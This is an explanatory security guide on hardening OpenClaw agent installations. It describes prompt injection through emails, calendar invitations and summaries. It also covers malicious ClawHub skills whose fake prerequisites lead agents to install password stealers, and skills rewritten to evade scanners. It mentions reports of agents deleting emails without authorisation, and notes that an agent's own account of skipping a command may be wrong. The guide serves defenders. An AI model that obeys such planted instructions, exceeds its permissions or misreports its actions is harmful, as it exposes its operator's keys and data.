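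The model makes a mistake in the fourth step, but every action it takes is within its permissions. Each permission is also there for a good reason, since the operator wants summaries of emails from new correspondents and the agent needs its shell for other work. The danger comes from giving both jobs to one agent.

Using a separate session for each email protects earlier emails from the new one, but it does not protect the server. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that the Gmail hook keeps conversations apart this way, yet the agent that receives each message keeps all its tools and its access to the workspace.

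MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw and identified seven attack techniques specific to it, each already demonstrated or used elsewhere. According to MITRE, an attacker's instructions can reach the agent through messages, web search results and third-party skills. Among other measures, it recommends restricting the use of tools on untrusted data. The agent could then still use the shell for the operator's own requests, but not while working on a stranger's email.

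### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent is at particular risk of leaking secrets when it has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out. Removing any one of these makes theft by prompt injection much harder. If the agent reads only what its owner writes, a stranger cannot mislead it. If it has no private data, it might send out spam or nonsense, but it has no secrets to leak. If it cannot send information out, a malicious email might still lead it to damage a file or misinform its owner, but the attacker does not receive the data.

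Security writers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", but not all define it the same way. ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities*, a press release from a company that scans skills, attributes the phrase to Palo Alto Networks and defines its third element as the ability to execute tools on the user's behalf. That condition is broader and also covers an attacker who wants to delete files rather than read them. For preventing theft, it is more useful to check whether the agent can send data out. An agent that can only search a folder executes a tool, but the search alone sends nothing to an attacker.

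The combination is easy to create by accident because the parts usually come from different places. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, written by an author from the services company Arcova, argues that one assistant can combine access to systems that organisations used to secure separately. Mail, files and chat each have their own permissions, and each set can be correct even though the program that reads the mail can also open the files. Home users don't usually have a security team to notice this, and they may add the mailbox in one month and the shell in another.

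An agent can send out private data through some actions that do not look like communication. A tool that only fetches web pages can leak private text if the agent puts it in the address it requests, where the website's owner can read it. A calendar entry with a guest produces an email to that guest. An agent's reply can also expose data if it appears in a group chat. A shell with an internet connection can send data in too many ways to list usefully.

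### Mapping the workflows of an installation

The owner can look for these combinations by hand, listing for each agent on the Gateway the sources of content it reads, the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the ways it can send something out. The settings contain much of this, including channels, hooks and tool restrictions. Other entries depend on how people use the installation. For instance, pasted text counts as a source, and so does the output of any program that processes a stranger's file.

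It helps to ask who could have written the text in each source, not just who can message the agent. Only the operator can write to the home server's agent on Telegram, but the operator's messages may include a forwarded email. The same question applies to memory, because if an agent that reads strangers' emails can also write to a memory file, text from an email can end up there and return in a later session that seems unrelated to email.

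After the repairs in the earlier example, the home server has a main agent with the shell and a second agent that summarises mail. The map looks like this, if the main agent keeps the calendar skill:

| | Main agent | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content it reads | Operator's messages, including forwarded text; calendar entries; files and command output | Emails from anyone |
| Tools it holds | Shell and the other tools the operator has left on | Messaging tools |
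| Data it can reach | Every file the operator's account can read, including API keys | The current email and the agent's own instruction files |
| Ways out | Any internet connection; calendar invitations; Telegram | Telegram and, by default, other conversations and services |

The main agent still has all three ingredients. Its calendar is an unexpected source of untrusted text, because on many services a stranger's invitation can appear there before the operator accepts it. If the operator then asks what is on tomorrow, the event's description enters the context of an agent with a shell and access to the keys. The repairs closed the path from the mailbox but not this one, and the audit's documentation lists no check for it.

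The next step is to break the path where doing so is least disruptive. The operator could set the calendar service to add only invitations they have accepted, which is slightly less convenient. This removes most strangers' text, though an accepted invitation can still contain a hidden instruction. The operator could also move the API keys to where the agent cannot read them. OpenClaw recommends keeping secrets out of the files an agent can reach, and moving the keys would also help against emails that the operator forwards.

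Running the shell in a sandbox without an internet connection would block the broadest route for sending data out, but it would also break the calendar skill if that skill uses the shell to contact the calendar service. The operator could instead give the skill to a third agent whose sandbox holds the calendar credentials and can connect only to that service. An attacker could still tamper with appointments and send private details to a guest in an invitation, but could not reach the other keys. That might be an acceptable risk for a calendar that contains nothing very sensitive.

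To break the path, something outside the model has to prevent one of the steps. A line in `AGENTS.md` telling the agent to ignore instructions in calendar entries is not enough, because the agent can still read the keys and send them. Redrawing the map after each change is worthwhile, because a new agent or a new connection between agents can create another path.

### A reader agent for the mail

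Moving the keys would do little to protect the mailbox, because the mail agent's job is to read untrusted content. OpenClaw recommends a *reader agent*, which has read-only tools or none. It summarises untrusted content and passes on only the summary. The mail agent on the home server is already close to this, but it still has messaging tools.

If the mail hook can deliver the reader agent's reply to one fixed Telegram chat, the agent does not need messaging tools, and the operator can remove them. The operator should also leave web tools off. Following a link in an email might improve the summary, but a web tool would give the agent a new way to send data out. The agent also needs its own workspace without the operator's memory file. If each email also starts a new session, the agent's context contains its own instructions and the email it is summarising, so an attacker who sends a malicious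 email could steal almost nothing except the email's own text.

The same attack now ends much earlier. The Gateway still accepts the email, the model still reads it, and an instruction in it may still mislead the model. But OpenClaw has not given the model the definition of a shell tool, and would not run a shell command for this agent even if the model generated a call for one. The attacker can influence only the text of the summary.

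This text can still do harm. Suppose an email claims to come from the operator's landlord and contains a hidden instruction to report new bank details for the rent. The operator then gets a Telegram message saying that the landlord has changed banks. The summary leaves out any odd sender address or clumsy wording that might have warned the operator, and it comes from a source the operator trusts, so a reader agent can make an ordinary fraud more convincing. It would help if the mail program, rather than the model, added the sender's real address to the message. The operator should also open the original email before paying anyone or following a link.

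A summary is more dangerous if it goes to the main agent. The operator might want this so that the main agent can add a dentist's appointment to the calendar. But a malicious email can trick the reader agent into adding an instruction to its summary, and the main agent has the tools to follow it. A flaw in OpenClaw once made this easier. According to GitLab's description, OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another as if the user had written them, with no record of their source. The main agent could have mistaken a stranger's words for the operator's. Labelling messages with their true source corrects that error, but the model still has to decide what to do with the text.

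The operator of the home server has already turned off access between agents, which is the safest choice as long as a person reads the summaries. If access is on and the list of permitted agents is missing or empty, all agents can message each other, although an owner could easily assume that an empty list permits none. To let the reader agent contact the main agent, the operator would have to turn access back on and name the permitted agents in `tools.agentToAgent.allow`.

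For the dentist's appointment, the reader could fill in a form with a date, a time and a place instead of giving the main agent a free-text summary, and a small program could reject anything that does not fit. An attacker would find it hard to hide an instruction in a date. The place is riskier because it consists of words, so the program might accept only places from a list. The attacker could still cause a false appointment, but would find it much harder to start a shell command. However, the form handles only the kinds of email that the operator anticipated, and everything else has to go to a person.

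OpenClaw advises against older or smaller models for untrusted inboxes because they are easier to mislead. Owners may still be tempted to use a small, cheap model because the job is simple. Without tools, a misled reader cannot do much on the server, but a smaller model will produce more false summaries.

The design also relies on the software to enforce the limits on the reader agent's permissions. GitLab describes an earlier flaw in which an agent could make OpenClaw attach any file on the system by giving the file's path in a certain form in its reply. A reader agent with no file tools could still have sent out a file this way. If its replies went only to the operator, the file would have gone to its owner, but in a group chat every member could have received it. A fixed destination for the summaries is therefore useful even when the agent appears to have nothing worth sending.

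### Damage without an attacker

Searching for untrusted content does not find workflows that go wrong without any such content. *OpenClaw Release Radar*, a news aggregator, mentions reports that OpenClaw agents took unauthorised actions, such as deleting emails from a Meta engineer's Gmail account. The account is brief and second-hand and does not explain the cause, so it is weak evidence about how such accidents happen. But such an accident is easy to imagine, since an agent that is allowed to tidy a mailbox usually has permission to delete emails.

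Suppose the operator of the home server gives the main agent access to a mailbox with 20,000 messages, asks it to suggest which to delete, and tells it to ask before deleting anything. That last instruction has the usual weakness of written rules, and it may also disappear. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches that limit, agent software commonly replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary mentions the clean-up but omits the instruction to ask first, the model continues the clean-up without that instruction.

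A trial run might not reveal the problem. With a test mailbox of twenty messages, the whole conversation fits into the context, so the rule stays there and the agent asks each time. The operator could reasonably conclude that the instruction works. Putting the rule in `AGENTS.md` is better than typing it into the chat, because OpenClaw then adds it to the context on every turn, but the model can still ignore it.

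The mail service can provide a firmer limit. If it offers a permission to read and label messages but not delete them, the agent can label messages for deletion and the operator can delete them by hand. The service will then block any deletion the agent attempts, regardless of what is in the model's context. If there is no such permission, the operator can make a backup first, or at least confirm that deleted messages stay in the bin for some weeks and that the agent cannot empty it. The operator could also approve each action, but would struggle to stay attentive through 20,000 requests.

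The workflow map should therefore also include actions the operator could not easily undo. On the home server these include deleting files, sending messages, inviting guests to an appointment and changing the network settings. Changing the network settings is a less obvious example, but it contributed to the lockout that Deng and colleagues described. An operator who is away from home may be able to reach the server only over the network, and so might have no way to reverse the change. The main agent should have permission to alter the firewall only if it needs to, and somebody at home should know how to switch the server off.

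## Scanning a skill before installing it

The home server's workflow map is accurate only if the calendar skill does just what its ClawHub page describes. A malicious skill could use the main agent's shell to steal the API keys, even if no email or stranger's invitation is involved. The operator should check the skill for malicious behaviour before installing it, because the agent can follow a skill's instructions as soon as it loads them. Skill scanners automate part of that check.

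### The malicious skills researchers found

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026 and found that 341 of them, or 12 per cent, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributes 335 of the malicious skills to what appears to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The campaign included the fake trading tools that Paul McCarty reported, as well as skills that claimed to summarise YouTube videos or keep software up to date. Twenty-nine had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so a user could install one through a typing error. Another 17 claimed to connect the agent to Google services, including Calendar, and the operator of the home server could easily have come across one.

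By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but their share had fallen below 8 per cent. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill at the time. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account. Totals of malicious skills are therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and they do not show how many people installed the skills.

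### How a fake prerequisite installs malware

The ClawHavoc skills all used nearly the same method. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. Windows users downloaded an archive and ran the program inside it, which recorded their keystrokes. Mac users followed a link to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server, and the script downloaded and started the malware. Koi identified the malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and personal files.

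ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares the method to ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades visitors to paste in a command that supposedly fixes a problem. With a skill, the attacker can also target the agent, because it reads the instructions too. In two skills that Unit 42 found in May 2026, the setup text directed the agent to the page with the command. The home server's main agent can run shell commands without approval, so a fake calendar skill would not need the operator to paste anything. If the operator asked about tomorrow's appointments, the agent would load the skill, read that it needed a helper program and possibly install it.

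Such a skill may contain only text and a link. The malware is on another server, so a scanner that looks for malware in the skill's own files won't find any. The attackers could also replace the download without changing the skill, so a new scan would examine the same text as before.

Removing the skill may not end the attack. Unit 42 reports that some of the fake updaters also created scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker's server after the owner deleted the skill. Anyone who has run a fake prerequisite should assume the attacker controls the machine, and should use a different machine to replace its passwords and keys.

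Koi also found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three used a fake login tool in much the same way. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever somebody ran a search. The sixth posed as a weather tool and sent a file of OpenClaw's credentials to an outside address. The search and weather tools had their malicious code inside the skill, where a scanner could at least read it.

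### Skills that passed the checks

ClawHub began screening skills in February, but between then and May Unit 42 found five malicious ones that the registry had not blocked. The two from May posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service. They reused the fake prerequisite with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's checks passed one and gave no verdict on the other, even though their text followed a pattern that researchers had already documented in more than 300 skills.

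A third skill installed Atomic Stealer, and the skill's author had packaged it so that scanners were unlikely to read the malicious part. The security company JFrog disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two skills worked without malware. One offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time the agent used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill led agents to pay cryptocurrency into the skill operator's wallet, and the operator could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any. Neither skill contains anything for an antivirus program to flag. To detect the problem, a scanner would have to judge whether the user would agree to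 what the skill does.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so the five cases show that the screening missed some malicious skills but cannot be used to estimate the proportion.

### What the scanners look for

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) divides the scanners that ClawHub used into three families by what they inspect. A *malware-reputation* service compares a skill's files with known malware. VirusTotal, for instance, collects results from about seventy antivirus engines and from services that rate web addresses. It is good at recognising a known password stealer inside a skill, but it has much less to work with if the skill consists of instructions or the program inside it is new.

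*Static analysis* searches code and text for risky patterns without running anything. The static scanner on ClawHub flagged 1,428 skills for dangerous ways of executing commands and 1,298 for reading credentials from environment variables. Such pattern-matching rules are fast and always produce the same result for the same file. However, a legitimate calendar skill also needs to read login credentials, and a rule that detects this can't distinguish it from a skill that will use them to steal from the user.

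Scanners can also use a *language model* to compare a skill's stated purpose with what its text and code would make the agent do. The model might, for example, flag a weather tool that reads a file of credentials. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes SkillSpector, a free scanner that combines the last two methods. It checks for 68 patterns in 17 categories, and the owner can add a language model to look for subtler mismatches. The weakness of this approach is that the model has to read text written by the skill's author, who could word it to mislead the model.

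These families overlap. VirusTotal also has a language-model component called Code Insight, which ClawHub has used since February 2026. Even scanners of the same type can disagree. A comparison on ramimac.me ran eight skill scanners with their language models turned off and looked at the five skills that each flagged most strongly. The 40 flags covered 35 different skills. The comparison classed none of them as malicious, although 31 of the flags correctly detected behaviour that turned out to be harmless. Five of the same eight scanners detected a known malicious skill that used a fake prerequisite.

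### From upload to registry verdict

Suppose the author published the calendar skill in February 2026, when OpenClaw announced the first version of the screening. ClawHub would have packed the skill's files into an archive, computed its hash and looked the hash up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had not analysed the archive before, ClawHub would have uploaded it to be scanned. Code Insight would then have summarised what the skill's instructions and code do. ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. Rescanning can catch malware that antivirus companies learn about after a skill has passed, but not a change the publisher makes to a web page that the skill links to.

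By the end of May, ClawHub was using VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector, none of which decided the outcome alone. ClawScan, the registry's own review system, gave their results to a language model along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The model issued a single registry verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. For 99.6 per cent of the skills that Koc and colleagues studied, this model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ClawHub also produced a *skill card*, which describes the skill and its risks. Having the registry sign the skill cryptographically was only a proposal.

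The pipeline has changed again since then. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says the audit page for a skill now combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's own risk analysis. An edition from September 2026 still listed VirusTotal as "malware telemetry", but the current one does not and doesn't explain why. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because A.I.G cannot inspect them. This is safer than accepting them unscanned, but it excludes some harmless skills.

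ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill is coherent, meaning that its name, description, requested access and content match what a user would expect. A skill that needs a password or runs commands can pass if it discloses this and has a good reason. ClawHub notes on its audit pages that ClawScan does not run the skill, so it bases its verdict on the files and on information about them from other systems.

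The owner sees a status and a risk level. `Pass` means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, although ClawHub hides low-confidence findings. `Review` means the owner should read the findings before installing the skill, and `Warn` indicates a more serious concern. Owners should not install a skill marked `Malicious`. They should wait if the status is `Pending` or `Error`, because the audit has not produced a result. The risk level measures how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended. A legitimate calendar skill might therefore get `Review` with medium risk, because it can change appointments and send invitations.

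OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that after a serious finding, ClawHub can also hide the publisher's skills until someone has reviewed the case, and can ban the account. Users can report skills, and ClawHub can restore a skill after a false alarm. These measures don't protect owners who have already installed the skill, because blocking a download does not remove existing copies.

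### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared the results of VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector for 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each on 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills (52.8 per cent), but the three rarely flagged the same ones.

The researchers measured the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. Static analysis and SkillSpector had the highest overlap, at 10.4 per cent, with both flagging 3,511 of the 33,779 skills that at least one of them flagged. VirusTotal's overlap was 9.4 per cent with SkillSpector and 6.5 per cent with static analysis. Of the 35,600 flagged skills, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 1.3 per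 cent of the flagged skills and 0.69 per cent of all skills in the study.

These numbers make some of the disagreement look larger than it is. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, almost half of the total, while static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434 of those, the overlap would have been only 13.5 per cent. It flagged 79 per cent of them. Of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner, 26,527 were flagged by SkillSpector.

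VirusTotal and static analysis provide better evidence of real disagreement, because they flagged similar numbers of skills. VirusTotal flagged 5,225, but static analysis flagged only 586 of these. If the flags had been assigned at random, about 343 skills would have had both. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and one when they agree completely. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

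The results look different again when the skills are grouped by ClawScan's verdict:

| Flagged by | All skills (67,453) | Clean (41,743) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,847 | 3,228 | 150 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 1,355 | 3,053 | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 13,633 | 19,209 | 14 |
| At least one | 35,600 | 15,273 | 20,171 | 156 |

SkillSpector flagged 75.3 per cent of the suspicious skills but only 6.8 per cent of the malicious ones. It flagged clean skills far more often than malicious ones, at 32.7 per cent. VirusTotal flagged 72.8 per cent of the malicious skills and 12.7 per cent of the suspicious ones.

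Koc and colleagues explain this by what each scanner inspects. Antivirus engines look for malware in the files bundled with a skill, whereas SkillSpector looks for broad permissions and undisclosed behaviour in the skill's instructions. In one of their examples, a skill that copies meeting notes to the owner's computer received the highest possible risk score from SkillSpector because it uses the owner's login, but a clean verdict from ClawScan because it discloses this. A suspicious verdict doesn't necessarily mean bad intent. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer received one for a television remote control skill that could take commands through channels its description did not properly disclose.

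The explanation is plausible, but SkillSpector's low figure may have another cause. The researchers counted skills with a missing or failed scan as not flagged. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were among the 206 malicious ones. SkillSpector may therefore never have assessed some of the 192 malicious skills it didn't flag.

The verdicts are also automated. People have confirmed that some skills in the dataset are malicious, but the researchers did not release those labels with this version. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which makes the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They therefore have an interest in saying that SkillSpector is specialised, rather than failing, when it does not flag malicious skills. They acknowledge that the automated labels are not ground truth, and they released the data so that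 others can check the comparison.

### What a simple blocking rule would do

An owner who doesn't want to read audit pages might prefer a fixed rule. Blocking every skill that VirusTotal flags would stop 5,225 skills, including 150 of the 206 that ClawScan labelled malicious. Blocking every skill that any of the three scanners flags would stop 35,600, including 156 of the 206. The stricter rule would block 30,375 more skills but catch only six more of the 206. It would also block more than a third of the skills with a clean verdict.

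The calculation gives a good idea of how much each rule would restrict an owner's choice. Blocking every skill with any flag would exclude more than half of the registry. Combining these scanners in the simplest way also doesn't reproduce the registry's judgement. Fifty of the malicious skills had no flag at all. ClawScan classified those skills using other information, such as a skill's origin, which neither rule uses.

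But 150 out of 206 is not VirusTotal's detection rate, because ClawScan received VirusTotal's result before reaching its verdict. A flag from VirusTotal could have led to the malicious label, and the two would then agree even if both were wrong. SkillSpector's results and the final verdicts also both involve a language model, so they could share some mistakes.

The table also counts malicious skills as clean if every check missed them. A skill like the TradingView one that passed ClawHub's audit in May would not appear as malicious. The stricter rule might be better than it looks, because it blocks 16,943 more suspicious skills than the VirusTotal rule does, and nobody has established how many of those are dangerous. The snapshot covers only skills that were public at the end of May, so it may leave out many that ClawHub had already removed.

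A malicious label also doesn't always mean that a skill would harm the person who installs it. One of the 206 is a browser tool that openly advertises ways around websites' bot detection. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it, just as an operator can forbid a skill that has a clean verdict. To measure a real detection rate, people would have to classify a sample of skills without first seeing the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues suggest adding human labels to a later version of the dataset, especially for skills on which the scanners disagree, but don't commit to it.

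### Why a scanner can be wrong in both directions

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reported in June 2026 that the company had got malicious test skills past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's skill scanner and all three scanners used by another marketplace, skills.sh. The company argues that better rules would help only a little. A skill can mix code, data and ordinary language in any combination, so a scanner has far more to analyse than in a conventional program. Running a strong language model over all of it is expensive, so scanners tend to use weaker models or read less of the skill. Attackers also have more time than defenders, because they can keep revising a skill until a publicly available scanner accepts it.

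The same instruction can also be harmless on one machine and malicious on another. Telling an agent to download software from a company's internal server is normal inside that company, but for anyone else it might give a stranger control of their software. The scanner usually has no information about where the owner will use the skill, so it has to rely on the skill's own description.

Trail of Bits found a legitimate script in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents that makes the office program LibreOffice load extra compiled code when it starts. Trail of Bits considers this about as suspicious as anything a skill could do, but the script apparently does it to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. A pattern rule in Cisco's scanner rated the script medium severity, and the scanner's language model rated it low. The low rating was reasonable, but the model seems to have reached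 it by accepting the explanation in the script, and a malicious skill can contain a convincing explanation too.

The company concludes that no scanner can detect malicious skills reliably, and it recommends human-curated collections, one of which it publishes. Its tests support the claim about reliability but don't show that scanning is useless, because most attackers may be less careful than the security professionals who wrote the test skills. VirusTotal's Code Insight identified all 314 skills from the account mentioned earlier as malicious, and blocking them would have protected anyone about to install one.

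The scanners' makers don't promise reliable detection either. Koc and colleagues call a flag "evidence to weigh, not a confirmed finding". When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". Treating a flag as evidence answers the complaint about false alarms well, since an owner can read the finding and decide whether the skill needs the access it describes. It helps less when a scanner misses something, because the owner sees a pass and has no finding to weigh.

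### Checking the calendar skill

Suppose the audit page for the home server's calendar skill shows `Review` and medium risk because the skill uses the operator's calendar login and can send invitations to other people. A calendar skill should be able to do both. But if the page also lists a finding that the skill reads browser data, the operator should look for another skill, even if the page offers an explanation.

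The operator should also read the skill's instructions, starting with the setup section. An instruction to install a helper program from an unfamiliar address, or to paste in a command from another website, is a good reason to stop. If the skill does need another program, the operator can get it from that program's maker instead of following the skill's link. It also helps to look for any web address that the skill tells the agent to read on every use, because the publisher can change that page after the audit, as the financial advice skill showed.

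A reader agent without tools could summarise the skill more safely than the main agent, but most skills are short enough for a person to read. In the ClawHub dataset, the main instruction file of clean skills had a median length of about 4,000 characters, and about a tenth of all skills included code files.

A further scan is most useful when the skill comes from somewhere other than ClawHub. The operator can run SkillSpector on a downloaded folder without installing the skill. Its static mode doesn't send the skill's text to a language-model provider, but it may miss a mismatch between the skill's description and its behaviour. For a skill from ClawHub, running SkillSpector again would mostly repeat the registry's own check. Koi's Clawdex adds a different check by comparing skills with the company's own list of malicious ones. It can also check installed skills, but it can't detect a malicious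 skill that Koi hasn't yet identified. Clawdex is itself a skill, and attackers have published fake security scanners on ClawHub, so the operator should follow the link from Koi's website instead of searching the registry.

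## Test runs, version pinning and control over where skills come from

An operator who reads every word of the calendar skill still can't know exactly what will happen on the home server, because the agent writes its own commands after reading the skill. These commands depend on the model, the operator's request and the result of each previous command. If the skill says to install a small calendar program, the agent might first check whether the program is already there, add an option of its own, and try another download site if the first one fails. A scanner that checks the skill's files can miss these steps because they may not appear there.

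### What an agent ran while following 39 skills

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured this difference in September. They sampled 40 ClawHub skills, one per publisher, that all the registry's checks had rated clean. They sorted commands into 33 classes by effect, such as reading credentials or running code from the internet, with a general class for shell commands that fit nowhere else. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 then followed each skill's documentation in a disposable container with no credentials or access to the host's files. One skill crashed the test program, leaving 39.

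The agent ran 144 commands, and only two appeared verbatim in the documentation. Another 92 were worded differently but belonged to a class of command found in the skill's code blocks. The remaining 50, or 34.7 per cent, belonged to a class found in none of the code blocks. One skill's instructions were to download a script and run it in a single step. When that failed, the agent saved the script to a file and displayed its contents instead.

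With only two verbatim matches, a list of approved command strings would be useless, but few people would expect an agent to copy commands exactly. The 34.7 per cent figure is more informative because it covers kinds of action that a reader of the code blocks might not have expected. However, all 50 of these commands fell into the general class, and the agent never produced a more serious class of action than the documentation contained. The comparison also ignored ordinary prose, which may have described some of these steps, and the commands came from only 14 skills.

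The sample was also unusual, because Taneja and Weber used only skills whose code blocks contained at least one specific class of action, which was true of about 1 per cent of the publishers' first skills. They tested one model on one day. An earlier run had given a similar figure, 36.6 per cent of 93 commands, but they had not kept the program that produced it. Both researchers work for Pheo, which sells an action gate, so they have a commercial interest in showing that reading skills is not enough. But they published every command from the new run, and they point out that the differences were not dangerous.

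### Testing a skill by running it

*Dynamic testing* means running a skill in a sandbox and recording what the agent does. ClawHub's audit doesn't include this step. Tencent's A.I.G, one of the scanners ClawHub uses, also examines skills by reading them. However, *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by A.I.G's developers, says that weaknesses in an agent's behaviour are visible only while the agent is running.

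*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a dynamic test for OpenClaw skills that chooses its tasks to suit each skill. A language model first reads the skill and lists the tools and sensitive data the skill might use, along with plausible attacks. It then writes ordinary-looking requests that should exercise those parts of the skill. For a calendar skill, the test might place a fake login file in the sandbox and ask the agent to move an appointment, to see whether the skill makes the agent read anything it doesn't need. If the skill needs an application that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, the test can supply a fake version that records what the agent tries to do with it.

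The test records the conversation, tool calls, files read and written, network requests and changes to memory. Another language-model step uses this record to judge whether the agent completed a harmless task, carried out a harmful action or refused one, or whether the evidence is insufficient. If a run fails because of a missing file or a timeout, the system tries to repair the set-up and runs the task again, so that a crash does not count as good behaviour.

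Lan and Xiao tested 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills and compared the results with those of several scanners that only read the files. SkillScanner is an independent scanner for OpenClaw skills, and Aguara is a more general tool for agents and software packages.

| Method | Malicious skills flagged (of 50) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime Skill Audit | 44 | 4 |
| SkillScanner | 35 | 6 |
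| SkillScanner with a language model | 49 | 45 |
| Aguara | 32 | 7 |

The dynamic test detected 88 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the harmless ones. SkillScanner with a language model detected more of the malicious skills, but only because it flagged almost every skill.

These rates may not hold on a real registry. The malicious skills came from attack research, and the researchers had generated some of them. The system also used lessons from an initial run on ten skills, and it is unclear whether those ten were among the 100. Without those lessons and the researchers' notes on common attacks, detection fell to 82 per cent and false alarms rose to 16 per cent.

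Harmless skills are also far more common on a registry than in this test. Suppose three skills in every thousand are malicious, roughly the share ClawHub's review labelled malicious in May. At Lan and Xiao's rates, a test of 10,000 skills would flag about 26 of the 30 malicious ones and about 800 harmless ones, so somebody would still have to read the records of more than 800 runs.

In another experiment, Lan and Xiao repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to make them less suspicious. SkillScanner detected none after the first round and Aguara none after the second, while the dynamic test still caught 19 or 20 in every round. This is good evidence that rewording can defeat a scanner without removing the harmful behaviour. But in each round the researchers kept the version that best evaded the static scanners, so the experiment doesn't show how the dynamic test would perform against an attacker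 trying to evade it.

A dynamic test can also detect a malicious skill whose script never runs. One such skill claimed to tidy up reports, but its script would have sent the agent's login file to an outside address if the text contained certain words. The agent read the script during the test and refused to run it, so no data left the sandbox. Lan and Xiao still counted the skill as detected because the test record included the script's contents.

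Lan and Xiao do not report how much time or money each audit takes. It must take more of both than a pattern search, since every skill needs several language-model steps and at least one complete agent run. Researchers have often screened skills before running them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that collected 98,380 skills but ran only 4,287 (4.4 per cent), which a static check had marked as suspicious. Screening reduces the work, but a skill that the static check does not flag never gets a test run.

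### What a test run can miss

A test run shows only what a skill does under the conditions of that run. If a skill starts copying files after a certain date, a test before that date will find nothing. A skill that looks for a cryptocurrency wallet may do nothing unusual on a machine without one. A test also can't show what a program from an outside server will do if the publisher later replaces it. The fake prerequisites and the financial advice skill found on ClawHub both relied on material that their publishers could change in this way.

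The agent may also stop before it reaches the dangerous step. In a separate experiment, Taneja and Weber gave an agent skills whose documentation included actions such as running a script from the internet. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of 53 skills. In an earlier version of the experiment, it did so with only 4 of 54, which the researchers think was mainly because it could not execute commands. In a pilot without execution, the agent used up its four turns checking whether its tools worked. A log from that run could have looked reassuring even though the agent never got as far as installing anything.

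A sandbox can also cause behaviour that would not happen on the owner's machine. Seven of the skills tried to use Homebrew, a program that installs software, but the container didn't have it. After one of these attempts failed, the agent next fetched and ran code from the internet, which it might not have done if Homebrew had worked.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) treats a run without malicious actions as insufficient evidence that a skill is harmless. It also keeps the agent's statements separate from the records of processes, files and network traffic. If the agent reports that it skipped a command, the tester should check those records, because the agent could be wrong.

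The operator of the home server can run a smaller test on a spare computer or a virtual machine, with a new calendar account and a file of fake API keys. The operator asks the agent to list, add, move and delete appointments, including one with a guest. The log should show connections to the model provider and the calendar service, and nothing should have opened the file of fake keys. Repeating the requests in a new session is useful because the agent may choose different commands the second time.

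### Keeping the version that passed

If the calendar skill passes, the operator should install the exact version that was tested. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the install command accepts a version number for ClawHub skills. For a skill marked `Review`, OpenClaw prints a link to the audit page and continues installing, so the operator has to read the page before running the command.

The operator can then *pin* the skill, or freeze it at that version. OpenClaw's *CLI* describes a separate program, `clawhub`, whose `pin` command can also record a reason. `clawhub` then won't update or overwrite the skill until somebody unpins it. The documentation for `openclaw skills update` doesn't mention pins, so until the operator has tried that command on an unimportant skill, it is safer not to use it with `--all`, which updates every skill from ClawHub.

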